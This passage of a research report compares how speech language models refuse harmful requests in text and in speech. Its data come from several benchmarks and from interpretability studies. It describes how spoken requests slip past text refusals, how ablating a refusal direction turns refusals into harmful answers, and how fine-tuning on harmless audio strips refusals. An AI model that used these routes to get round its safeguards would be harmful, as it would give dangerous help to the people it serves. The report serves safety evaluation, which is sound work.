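A better test would check whether the model understood the request before classifying its reply. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,400 unsafe prompts in a single synthetic voice. It set aside the prompts that a model had misunderstood and sorted the other replies into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with warnings, and plainly harmful answers. Qwen2-Audio refused 46.21% of the prompts it understood, gave harmless answers to 41.88%, and gave risky or harmful answers to 11.44%. For Microsoft's Phi-4-multimodal, the figures were 49.97%, 39.58% and 9.91%. When these models understood a request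 but didn't refuse it, they usually gave a harmless answer.

They didn't test SALMONN, which would need a more careful check of understanding. An accurate transcript isn't enough, since SALMONN transcribes well but answers badly. Harmless spoken questions on the same subjects would be a better check. Yang and colleagues already have a harmless counterpart for each of their 350 questions, but they used these only to compare internal representations. The share of these harmless questions that got a relevant spoken answer would give a rough value for r.

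The comparison between text and speech should then cover only requests that the model understood in both forms, because otherwise the speech results would come from an easier set. Vicuna should get the same written requests in the same template, with several attempts at each, to show whether SALMONN has lost refusals that Vicuna gives only some of the time. Each reply needs one of four labels: refusal, harmful answer, harmless answer, or irrelevant. Risky answers with warnings can count as harmful, as Aloufi and colleagues count them.

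SALMONN allows one further test because its added LoRA matrices have an adjustable scaling factor, normally 4, that sets how strongly they alter Vicuna. At zero, SALMONN should behave exactly like Vicuna on text, which would confirm that the templates match. Tang and colleagues found that lowering the factor to about 2 made a version from an earlier training stage much better at spoken tasks it had not been trained on, but worse at transcription. A tester could give that earlier version the harmful spoken requests at several settings. If relevant replies became more common as the factor fell, and most of the new ones were harmful, confusion had been hiding compliance. If most of the new ones were refusals, confusion had been suppressing refusals that Vicuna could still give.

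## Speech models grouped by the safety training of their backbones

If weak refusals come mainly from backbones that never had safety training, speech models built on base checkpoints should give more harmful answers than those built on instruction-tuned ones. In JALMBench, Peng and colleagues gave ten open speech models the same plainly worded requests in text and speech, which allows a rough check. The expected difference appears with text requests, though two models account for most of it, while the two groups have almost the same average with spoken requests.

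The 2026 version of JALMBench, which Peng and colleagues published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, has 246 such requests, up from 50 in the 2025 version. One reply therefore changes a rate by only 0.4 percentage points. The JALMBench figures below are from the 2026 version unless marked as 2025.

The requests come from four existing test sets, including AdvBench and HarmBench, and average about 12 words. Google's text-to-speech system read them in a neutral American voice. Each model gave one reply per request, choosing the most probable token at each step. GPT-4o scored the replies on a five-point scale. A reply that engages with the request without any warning, but isn't glaringly inappropriate, scores 3 and doesn't count as harmful. People checked 180 of GPT-4o's verdicts and disagreed with three. The results table has no refusal rates, so a low figure means few harmful answers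 but doesn't prove that the model refuses.

### The groups differ on text but not on speech

The first two numeric columns give harmful-answer rates in percent. The last column gives each model's score on a spoken multiple-choice quiz, which is used later to measure comprehension.

| Speech model | Backbone | Text | Speech | Speech − text | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spirit LM | Llama 2 7B, base | 56.1 | 27.2 | −28.9 | 9.7 |
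| GLM-4-Voice | GLM-4-9B-Base | 18.7 | 19.5 | +0.8 | 52.5 |
| VITA-1.0 | Mixtral 8x7B, base | 12.6 | 41.5 | +28.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Qwen-7B, probably base | 6.9 | 7.3 | +0.4 | 44.2 |
| SpeechGPT | LLaMA-13B (base) or Vicuna-7B | 29.8 | 20.7 | −9.1 | 3.3 |
| SALMONN 13B | Vicuna 13B | 38.2 | 38.6 | +0.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 9.6 | 58.9 | +49.3 | 27.3 |
| VITA-1.5 | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 12.6 | 14.6 | +2.0 | 71.2 |
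| Freeze-Omni | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 9.8 | 13.0 | +3.2 | 30.8 |
| DiVA | Llama 3 8B, almost certainly Instruct | 5.3 | 7.7 | +2.4 | 36.0 |

Peng and colleagues didn't group the models by backbone, so the averages in the next table were calculated for this report from their rates, weighting each model equally. The table shows the averages with and without SpeechGPT and DiVA because the origins of these two models are not fully settled.

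| Group | Models | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, with SpeechGPT | 5 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| Base, without SpeechGPT | 4 | 23.6 | 23.9 |
| Vicuna (SALMONN only) | 1 | 38.2 | 38.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, with DiVA | 4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Instruction-tuned, without DiVA | 3 | 10.7 | 28.8 |
| Instruction-tuned, with DiVA but without LLaMA-Omni | 3 | 9.2 | 11.8 |

The base group's average on text is about two and a half times the instruction-tuned group's. The gap disappears on speech, but only because of LLaMA-Omni. Without that model, the instruction-tuned average on speech would be about half the base average.

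Six people also recorded all 246 requests. On these recordings, the averages were 24.2% for the base group (including SpeechGPT) and 23.7% for the instruction-tuned group (including DiVA), so the synthetic voice does not explain the lack of a gap on speech.

Leaving out DiVA, the 2025 version gave similar results. The base group averaged 22.8% on text and 18.8% on speech, and the instruction-tuned group averaged 4.0% and 22.0%. But individual models changed a lot. In 2025, Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 gave no harmful answers to the 50 spoken requests, and Qwen2-Audio gave none to the written ones. If Freeze-Omni's true rate on those requests had been 13%, the chance of it giving no harmful answers to all 50 would have been less than 0.1%. So the larger set probably contains requests that these models are more likely to answer, and a zero on the smaller set wasn't good evidence of reliable refusal.

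### Nine models are a small sample

With 246 requests, a rate of about 10% has a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 points. The small number of models creates more uncertainty, because the two groups being compared contain only five and four models.

The gap between the two groups is suggestive but weak evidence that backbone type matters. The nine models can be divided into a group of five and a group of four in 126 ways, and in 7 of these the group of four has an average text rate at least as low as that of the real instruction-tuned group. If backbone type had nothing to do with the rates, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would therefore turn up about 6% of the time. Without SpeechGPT, the figure is 7 in 70, or 10%. The calculation also treats the models as independent, although VITA-1.5 and Freeze-Omni share a backbone.

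The gap on text also depends heavily on Spirit LM. Excluding it lowers the base group's average from 24.8% to 17.0%, and excluding SpeechGPT as well lowers it to 12.7%, only about 3 points above the instruction-tuned group.

The spread within each group is more informative than the averages. Text rates ranged from 5.3% to 12.6% for the four models with instruction-tuned backbones, and from 6.9% to 56.1% for those with base backbones. In this small set, an instruction-tuned backbone predicts a fairly low text rate. A base backbone predicts very little, because some models built on one were about as safe on text as the instruction-tuned group and others were less safe.

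### Low rates from base checkpoints

Qwen2-Audio is the clearest exception among the models with base backbones. It gave harmful answers to 17 of the 246 written requests, fewer than every instruction-tuned model except DiVA, and to 18 of the spoken ones, fewer than every instruction-tuned model.

Qwen2-Audio shows that a speech model built on a base backbone doesn't necessarily have a high harmful-answer rate. Alibaba's later training may have supplied refusals that Qwen-7B lacked, but Qwen-7B may already have refused many such requests. Because Qwen-7B's own rate is unknown, it is unclear which stage of training produced the refusals.

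Many of its safe replies may not be refusals either, since Aloufi and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio often gave harmless answers instead.

Qwen2-Audio's protection is also uneven across languages. When Peng and colleagues translated the spoken requests, most models gave fewer harmful answers, probably because they understood less. Qwen2-Audio's rate of harmful answers stayed near 8% in Chinese but rose to 27.2% in Portuguese and 25.2% in Korean, possibly because its safety examples, if it had any, were mostly in English and Chinese.

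GLM-4-Voice looked like a second strong exception in the 2025 version, with rates of 10% on text and 12% on speech. That case is weaker on the larger set, where the model's text rate is 18.7%, about double the instruction-tuned average but still far below Spirit LM's.

GLM-4-Voice's rate on speech is uncertain because Peng and colleagues give 19.5% in their main comparison and 26.4% in their tables on voices and languages, apparently for the same recordings. The higher figure seems more likely, since the model scored between 24.8% and 32.5% with every other English voice they tried. Using it would raise the base group's average on speech from 23.2% to 24.6%, but would not change how the groups compare.

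Later training probably reduced harmful answers in GLM-4-Voice, because its rate of 18.7% is low compared with most base checkpoints. The most reliable way to check would be to give GLM-4-9B-Base the same written requests.

### LLaMA-Omni refuses in text and answers in speech

Despite its safety-trained backbone, LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 9.6% of the written requests and 58.9% of the spoken ones, the highest rate for spoken requests of any model in the benchmark. The spoken rate stayed between 56.5% and 68.0% across all the English voices, so the result didn't depend on one recording.

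Inherited weakness can't explain a gap like that. The model still withholds harmful answers when it reads the requests, so the problem is that spoken requests don't trigger the same behavior. Peng and colleagues found some support for this when they plotted the model's last-layer activations in two dimensions for harmful, harmless and adversarial requests. The three kinds formed separate clusters in text but a single cluster in speech. For Qwen2-Audio, the clusters were separate in both. These plots, like similar ones by Yang and colleagues, are only suggestive.

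DiVA, which also builds on Llama 3, gave harmful answers to only 7.7% of spoken requests, so a speech model with a safety-trained backbone can avoid this failure.

VITA-1.0 has a base backbone but shows the same pattern as LLaMA-Omni, with a rate of 12.6% on text and 41.5% on speech. Peng and colleagues attribute both gaps to too little safety training on audio. These two models also account for the benchmark's headline finding that speech is more dangerous than text. Across all 12 models, including the commercial GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average rate rises from 17.0% on text to 21.5% on speech. Without LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0, it falls from 18.2% on text to 15.8% on speech.

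For six of the ten open models, the text and speech rates are within about 3 points of each other (counting GLM-4-Voice at 19.5%). In those models, whatever explains the text rate probably explains most of the speech rate too. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that speech input had a small effect on Qwen2-Audio when the recording came without a written request for steps.

### Does the type of encoder matter more?

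Peng and colleagues instead attribute the pattern to architecture, which they call "decisive". They argue that discrete speech tokens combined with mixed audio and text training carry safety over to speech better than continuous vectors do. If they are right, grouping models by backbone misses the main cause.

Their own results only weakly support this. Of the models that use continuous vectors, SALMONN, Qwen2-Audio, DiVA, Freeze-Omni and VITA-1.5 all have gaps of 3.2 points or less between text and speech. Only LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 have large gaps. Among the discrete models, SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave fewer harmful answers in speech, but Peng and colleagues attribute this to poor performance on audio. The main remaining evidence is GLM-4-Voice, whose gap is either 0.8 or 7.7 points, depending on which of the two rates given for speech is correct.

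The benchmark also can't separate any effect of discrete tokens from an effect of the backbone, because none of the three discrete models has a backbone with known safety training. Peng and colleagues describe speech models as typically extending a "pre-aligned" text model and partly inheriting its safety. But the base checkpoints in their own table may have had little alignment for the speech models to inherit.

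### What else differs between the groups

The comparison of instruction-tuned with base backbones is partly a comparison of newer models with older ones. SpeechGPT and SALMONN, which have two of the three highest text rates, date from 2023. All the models with instruction-tuned backbones came out later, when developers of text models generally paid more attention to refusals. Size probably matters less, because most of the ten models have between 7 and 9 billion parameters. SALMONN and VITA-1.0 are larger, and both have high rates on speech.

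Comprehension is a more serious problem for the speech results. Peng and colleagues gave the models 455 spoken multiple-choice questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The instruction-tuned models averaged 41.3% and the base group 27.9%. If the base group understood fewer of the harmful requests, its harmful-answer rate on speech understates how often it would answer requests it understood, which could partly explain the lack of a gap between the groups.

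However, the quiz can't be used to correct the rates. SALMONN scored 2.6%, far below chance, so it rarely chose an option at all. Yet it gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the spoken requests, so it must have understood many of them. The quiz questions last 19 seconds on average and require a particular form of answer, whereas the harmful requests are short.

The text condition wasn't the same for every model either. Six models in the benchmark require audio input, so Peng and colleagues added one second of silence to their written requests. These include three of the four models with instruction-tuned backbones but only one in the base group, VITA-1.0, which scored 12.6%, slightly above the 10.7% average for those three. Silence can change a model's behavior considerably, as Yang and colleagues found with Qwen-Audio, although it clearly didn't suppress harmful answers in SALMONN. Without text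 results for the same models in the same format, we can't tell how much of the gap between the groups comes from the added silence.

Peng and colleagues also kept each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's request. This is sensible for measuring how a model behaves in practice, but it means some of the differences may come from the prompts. In a separate test, adding one of three safety instructions to the prompts reduced the average harmful-answer rate on speech from 21.5% to between 9.2% and 11.9%, without any change to the weights. That reduction is nearly as large as the gap between the two groups on text.

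Safety data added during speech training is the most important confounder for the backbone explanation, and developers have published very little about it. GLM-4-Voice, for example, could have been trained on thousands of refusal examples or none. If developers who start from base checkpoints add more safety data to compensate, a comparison of the finished models will make those checkpoints look safer than they were.

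### Newer models refuse in both text and speech

More recent open models refuse harmful requests much more reliably. *VoxSafeBench* tested Kimi-Audio, Xiaomi's MiMo-Audio and Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni on explicitly harmful requests in 20 categories, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The requests came as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages and emotions, sometimes over background noise. The table gives the percentage of English requests that each model refused.

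| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 |

None of the open models' refusal rates fell by more than 1.2 points when the requests moved from text to speech. In Chinese, their refusal rates were still above 91% in every form. The team discarded any recording in which a speech recogniser got more than 5% of the words wrong, so the results give little evidence of how the models respond to requests that are hard to hear.

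"Refusal" here includes replies that deflect the request or redirect the user to safe help, as long as they contain no harmful details. Aloufi and colleagues counted harmless answers separately, and adding them to Phi-4-multimodal's refusals would raise its refusal rate from about 50% to about 90%.

Both benchmarks tested GPT-4o-Audio, so their results can be compared through it. It gave harmful answers to 3.3% of spoken requests in JALMBench, and at most 3.0% of its replies to clean English speech in VoxSafeBench could have been harmful. By that standard, Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni look safer than most of the open models that Peng and colleagues tested. The comparison is only approximate because the requests and judges differ and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o-Audio.

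However, the newer models provide little evidence about the effect of backbone type. *VoxSafeBench* doesn't identify the checkpoints they started from or the safety data they received. Their developers may have chosen safer backbones, added refusals during speech training, or done both, and any of these could produce rates above 90%. All three open models are also so close to the maximum that a difference in backbones could explain very little variation among them.

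These refusals don't seem to depend on a general ability to recognise harm. MiMo-Audio refused 93.3% of the written English requests but classified only 12.3% as unsafe when asked directly. Kimi-Audio refused 98.5% of the requests in clean English speech and classified 58.5% as unsafe. The wording of the yes-or-no question could account for part of this gap. But the gap also fits the evidence from text models that refusal depends heavily on how a reply begins, which developers can train at any stage, including after they have added audio.

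## What speech training changes when the backbone is held constant

When speech models have different backbones, differences in their refusal rates can also reflect every other difference in how developers trained them. Comparing models with the same backbone avoids much of this problem. If two speech models share an ancestor and only one refuses spoken requests, the ancestor alone can't explain the difference. Comparing a speech model with its own ancestor is even better.

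Few studies allow either comparison. Those that do suggest that refusals depend on the backbone but can fail on speech even when the backbone refuses reliably in text.

### Refusals depend on the backbone's middle and later layers

Foo and Lee investigated which part of a speech model is responsible for refusing spoken requests. They paired each of 588 harmful requests from three test sets, AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, with a harmless request on the same subject. For example, they paired a request to write malware with a question about how security teams contain it. A synthetic voice read all the requests aloud.

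The measure of refusal was the first token of the reply. Let R be the tokens that usually open a refusal, such as "I" and "Sorry", and C the tokens that usually open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". The refusal margin for a request x is

G(x) = log [ P(R|x) / P(C|x) ]

where P is the model's probability of starting with a token from that set. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful requests was 6.85, which corresponds to odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of a refusal opening.

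The researchers fitted a refusal direction, like the one found in text chat models, at several points in the model. They then removed the direction at one point at a time and measured the margin again. To check that the directions generalised, they fitted them on ten categories of harm and tested them on four others. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Omni, whose backbone has 28 layers.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in the refusal margin |
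|---|---|
| Projector, where audio enters the backbone | −0.013 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25, so a compliant opening became slightly more probable than a refusal. Removing even 16 dimensions at the projector changed it by only −0.14. In the other four models, the largest effects were also inside the backbone.

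Text and speech seem to use much of the same mechanism. Foo and Lee fitted a second direction on written requests, which bypass the audio parts. Removing this text direction while Qwen2.5-Omni processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. When the model processed text, removing the speech direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. Since every recording was a word-for-word reading, the model may turn speech into something like an internal transcript and then treat it as text.

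The −7.10 effect at layer 16 partly reflects how the requests were phrased. The harmful ones were natural commands, while the harmless ones came from templates, so the direction captures some of that difference. When the researchers refitted it with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect shrank to −1.79. That changes the odds by a factor of about 6 instead of about 1,200, and it is smaller than the 3.55 cut-off they used for counting a layer as part of the important band. They also fitted eight directions to differences between sets of harmless requests, and one of these changed the margin by 1.89, about as much as the refitted direction did. Layer 16 still mattered far more than layer 8, where the refitted effect was −0.03, but the evidence that the direction represents harm specifically is weak, which is why the researchers call it "refusal-linked".

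A change in the first token may not change the answer. Removing the direction turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, but only 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's, although the margins fell by similar amounts. The audio parts may still matter despite the small effect at the projector. Blanking the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7 in a test with 16 recordings, and a mechanism spread over many positions in the audio could have gone undetected.

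### Why this doesn't show that weak backbones cause weak refusals

The backbone generates every answer, so we would expect refusals to depend on its layers in almost any speech model, whether the model inherited the ability to refuse from its ancestor or learned it during speech training. Damage from speech training would usually be in the backbone as well. Finding the refusal mechanism there therefore doesn't tell us when the model acquired it or when it stopped working.

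Foo and Lee describe the backbone as inherited, but their text direction comes from the language model inside the finished speech model. They don't report testing inheritance by fitting the direction on the original text checkpoint and then removing it from the speech model. If this worked as well as removing their own direction, it would be good evidence that speech training had left the mechanism in place.

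The choice of models also limits what we can infer. Qwen2.5-Omni, the model used in most of the detailed tests, refused every harmful request in its baseline test. LLaMA-Omni refused almost nothing, so the researchers excluded it before looking for a refusal direction. The results are therefore evidence of what working refusals depend on, but they explain very little about why LLaMA-Omni, the model that most needs explaining, so rarely refuses.

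Recognising harm isn't enough to make a model refuse either. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, a simple readout separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing that information hardly changed the margin. Some of the separation may come from the templates. Still, a speech model could plausibly inherit the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones without acting on it.

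### Models from the same family refuse at very different rates

Foo and Lee's baseline results allow comparisons within two families of text models.

| Speech model | Backbone as named | Spoken harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Qwen2.5-7B | 100% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | Qwen2.5-7B | 68% |
| DeSTA2.5 | Llama 3.1 | 87% |
| Ultravox v0.4.1 | Llama 3.1 | 83% |
| LLaMA-Omni | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | almost none |

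If the models in each family started from the same backbone, these differences would have to come from later training or from how the models process audio. But most of the exact backbones are unconfirmed, so even the two models built on Qwen2.5-7B may have started from different versions of it. Of the five models, only LLaMA-Omni has a firmly identified backbone, because two separate benchmarks list that backbone as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

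The Llama comparison is more useful than the Qwen one because the model that refuses least, LLaMA-Omni, is the one we know started from a safety-trained checkpoint. A backbone that was never safety-trained therefore can't explain its low refusal rate, whatever Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started from.

The gap between the two Qwen models is harder to interpret, and probably less serious than it looks. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 41 requests, or 68%, which implies a test of only about 60 requests. Roh and colleagues tested both models on all 520 spoken AdvBench requests before doing any fine-tuning of their own. Audio Flamingo 3 gave harmful answers to 7.69% of them and Qwen2.5-Omni to 0.19%, a gap of 7.5 points, compared with the 32-point gap in refusals. Most of the requests in the smaller test also came from AdvBench, so when Audio Flamingo 3 didn't refuse, many of its replies were probably harmless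 or irrelevant.

Audio Flamingo 3's refusals could have changed at several points in its training. According to its technical report, *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025), the developers kept the language model frozen for the first two stages and later trained LoRA adapters for it. They then fine-tuned the entire model to make a separate chat version. Testing the saved models from each stage on the same text requests would show whether any stage removed refusals.

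A different complication with DeSTA2.5 is that it receives an automatic transcript along with the audio. It may be relying on the transcript when it refuses a spoken request, so its 87% is weak evidence of whether refusals carry over to sound.

### LLaMA-Omni compared with its own ancestor

*VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) provides the best available comparison of a speech model with the language model it was built from. The researchers gave voice assistants the 520 AdvBench requests as text and as synthetic speech, and counted replies containing stock refusal phrases. For comparison, they built a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the speech and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers. The cascade's result on text gives the refusal rate of the original language model.

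| System | Refused in text | Refused in speech |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with Whisper for speech | 502 (96.54%) | 510 (98.08%) |
| LLaMA-Omni | 512 (98.46%) | 59 (11.35%) |

The counts here come from the published percentages. LLaMA-Omni failed to refuse 461 of the 520 spoken requests, which divide up as follows:

461 = (520 − 502) + (502 − 512) + (512 − 59) = 18 − 10 + 453

Inherited weakness accounts for 18 requests, and the speech training improved text refusals by a net 10. The remaining 453 requests are due to the speech-input effect. LLaMA-Omni failed to refuse only 8 written requests in total, so the net improvement can't include a loss of more than 8 of its ancestor's text refusals.

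Counting phrases is a crude way to measure refusals, and some of the 461 replies to speech may have been irrelevant. But Peng and colleagues found that LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to more than half of the spoken requests in JALMBench, so irrelevance can't explain most of the failure. Poor recordings can't explain most of it either, because the cascade transcribed the same requests and refused nearly all of them.

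Refusals on text survived the speech training, but the training made the backbone much worse at following instructions about the form of its answers. On IFEval, which tests this ability, the ancestor scored 73.91% in text by the stricter of two measures, and LLaMA-Omni scored 45.38%.

According to *WavChat* (2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, LLaMA-Omni's developers first trained the adapter and the language model together, with speech as input and text as output. If few or none of those examples were refusals, the model may have learned to answer any spoken request. This is a guess about the data, but it would explain why the model refuses requests in text and complies with them in speech, with the same weights. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that DiVA, whose developers kept Llama 3 frozen, refused 98.27% of the spoken requests.

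Their results also show that a weak backbone sometimes accounts for few of a speech model's failures to refuse. Qwen2-Audio refused 96.73% of the requests in both text and speech, although it probably started from a base checkpoint. VITA, built on base Mixtral, refused 95.19% in text but only 26.73% in speech. Every speech model that accepted text refused at least 86% of the written requests, so the large failures occurred only in speech. AdvBench is an easy test because its requests are so blunt, and less obvious requests might reveal more inherited weakness.

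### Training on harmless audio can remove refusals

LLaMA-Omni's text refusals survived its speech training, but Roh and colleagues have shown that further training can remove a finished speech model's refusals of spoken requests. They fine-tuned Kimi-Audio, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni on harmless audio, freezing the encoders and using LoRA to change only the backbones. They then tested the models on harmful spoken requests and used a separate classifier to judge the replies.

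The training data came from four sets of ordinary material. The main one, SD-QA, has 6,083 spoken factual questions in 11 English accents. The researchers compared random control samples from it with samples chosen for their similarity to harmful requests in an embedding space. The table gives harmful-answer rates on AdvBench, in percent.

| Speech model | Before fine-tuning | After random samples (25%, 50%, 75% of SD-QA) | Highest rate after audio training |
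|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62 | 5.38, 2.88, 32.69 | 87.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69 | 13.85, 18.27, 24.62 | 32.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19 | 5.19, 12.31, 10.96 | 37.69 |

The 87.12% is an extreme case. It came from training on one selected quarter of SD-QA, and training on half of the data, selected the same way, gave 27.50%. The random samples are a better guide to ordinary training. Training on them raised the rate in eight of nine cases, though usually by much less. Kimi-Audio's rates also vary so much (5.38%, 2.88%, 32.69%) that the exact figure for any single run deserves little weight.

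General damage to the models can't explain the increases. On a set of reasoning tasks, the fine-tuned models scored between 5.3 points lower and 0.7 points higher than before. A system prompt telling the models to decline harmful requests brought the AdvBench rate back to 0.58% or less in the three badly affected versions tested. These versions could evidently still refuse, although such a prompt might make any instruction-following model refuse.

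Roh and colleagues also argue that the models still recognise harmful requests and have only stopped refusing them. Their measurements show that activity along a refusal direction falls sharply in the later layers. But they calculated that direction by comparing requests each model refused with requests it answered, and Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of the 520. The frozen encoder ensures that the sound reaches the backbone unchanged, but the backbone could still have lost its ability to recognise harm.

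The experiment shows that training on harmless audio can remove refusals. It doesn't show that this happened to speech models built from base checkpoints, because all three models tested refused well at the start. Kimi-Audio's rate of harmful answers could rise from 4.62% to 87.12% only because it started so low. A model built from a checkpoint that already answered most harmful requests would have had far fewer refusals to lose.

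Fine-tuning a finished speech model on a few thousand questions also differs from teaching a text model to process sound, which usually takes far more data and may include examples that teach the model to refuse. Some choices of fine-tuning data lowered the harmful-answer rate. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the questions least similar to harmful requests reduced its rate on AdvBench to below 7.69% in all six conditions.

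The tests after fine-tuning also used only spoken requests, so it is unclear whether the training removed refusals in both text and speech or only in speech. Only a loss in both would count as adaptation loss as this report uses the term. Giving the fine-tuned models the same requests in text would settle the question.

### The closest precedent comes from vision

Research on vision-language models has come closer to a controlled test. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained different models related to Llama 2 7B the same way. They first trained a small adapter between an image encoder and the language model, then trained the adapter and the language model together. They removed unsafe text and images from the data beforehand, so harmful examples are an unlikely cause of any change.

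The rates below are for text-only harmful requests. Tulu 2 is a version of Llama 2 that its developers trained on example answers but not on preferences.

| Text model | Harmful answers before vision training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 10.4% | 54.4% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 11.6% | 58.7% |
| Tulu 2 7B | not reported | 64.7% |

For the first two models, this measures adaptation loss from the exact ancestor. Llama 2 Chat had deliberate safety training and Vicuna had copied refusals, yet after adaptation they were within about 4 points of each other. (Another of the paper's tables gives 58.6% for what appears to be the same adapted Llama model, which would make the two almost identical.) A final round of safety training brought both down to about 1%, but the models also refused most of a set of harmless questions. In both cases, the later training mattered far more than the choice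 between these two ancestors.

However, the 44-point rise for Llama 2 Chat overstates the rise for plainly worded requests. The average combines SORRY-Bench with WildJailbreak, a set built around attempts to get past refusals, and the published figures imply that WildJailbreak makes up about 88% of it. On SORRY-Bench alone, the rate still rose fourfold, from 6.5% to 26.2%, but the 54.4% average shouldn't be compared with results for plain requests in speech research.

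Vicuna gave harmful answers far more often than Llama 2 Chat in other tests, including HarmBench, but in Lee and colleagues' tests the two started at almost the same rate, so they didn't really compare a weak backbone with a strong one. They also didn't include the base checkpoint of Llama 2, which is the comparison needed for models like Qwen-Audio.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, write that language models lose safety when developers adapt them to audio, and in support they cite a paper by Lee and others that appears to be the vision study. The vision training removed refusals on text and left the model's average score on general language tasks unchanged at 51.4%, whereas LLaMA-Omni kept its refusals on text and lost much of its ability to follow instructions. These two examples can't establish a general difference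 between vision and speech, but they are a good reason not to assume that the vision result applies to speech.

### The experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would apply one speech training recipe to two checkpoints of the same family and size, the base model and the safety-trained release. Each checkpoint would answer a set of harmful requests in text before speech training, then answer the same requests in both text and speech afterward, giving six results in total.

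The two versions should train on the same audio, in the same order, with the same settings. They should also learn from the same written answers, because if each text model generated its own, one version would learn to refuse and the other to comply. The researchers should search the shared answers for refusals and either remove them or report how many remain. All the tests should use the same prompt format, because base checkpoints are very sensitive to it.

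Four outcomes would be especially informative. The table illustrates them with invented refusal counts out of 100 requests, first for the ancestor on text, then for the speech model on text, and finally for the speech model on speech.

| Base version | Safety-trained version | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 40, 40, 40 | 95, 95, 95 | Speech models inherit their weakness |
| 40, 35, 35 | 95, 45, 45 | Speech training removes refusals |
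| 40, 40, 10 | 95, 95, 15 | Speech fails to trigger refusals |
| 40, 85, 85 | 95, 95, 95 | Later training supplies refusals the base lacked |

Comparing the last number in each version shows the practical effect of choosing a different checkpoint. Starting from the safety-trained model would add 55 refusals on speech in the first outcome, but only 10, 5 and 10 in the other three. So replacing a base checkpoint might not help much, even if it refuses badly. Real results would probably be a mixture of these outcomes, and the researchers would need to compare replies request by request.

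Training a third version from the safety-trained checkpoint, using transcripts of the same recordings for the same number of steps, would help separate the effect of speech from that of training in general. If refusals on text fell as far as with audio, the cause would be the extra training and not the sound. Roh and colleagues used this kind of control, and for Audio Flamingo 3 the audio and the transcripts had opposite effects.

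The chat release would still differ from the base checkpoint in instruction tuning as well as safety training. To isolate the effect of safety training, researchers could instruction-tune the base checkpoint twice, once with refusals in the data and once without. Olmo 3 would be a convenient model family to start from because it has public checkpoints from every training stage.

The experiment should use several hundred requests. With 500, the 95% margin of error for a difference between two rates near 50% is about 6 points if the samples are independent. Repeating each training run at least three times is just as important, given how much the fine-tuned versions of Kimi-Audio varied. Replies should be labeled as refusals, harmful answers, harmless answers or irrelevant answers. The models should also answer harmless spoken questions to show that they understand speech.

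Nobody seems to have published this experiment for a speech model. Chen and colleagues come closest to supplying half of it, with results for LLaMA-Omni and its ancestor (97%, 98% and 11%) that resemble the safety-trained version in the third outcome. A model built from base Llama 3.1 with the same recipe would supply the other half. The compute needed should be manageable for a small adapter and a modest dataset, since Lee and colleagues took about six hours on four H100 GPUs to adapt each of their 7-billion-parameter models to images.
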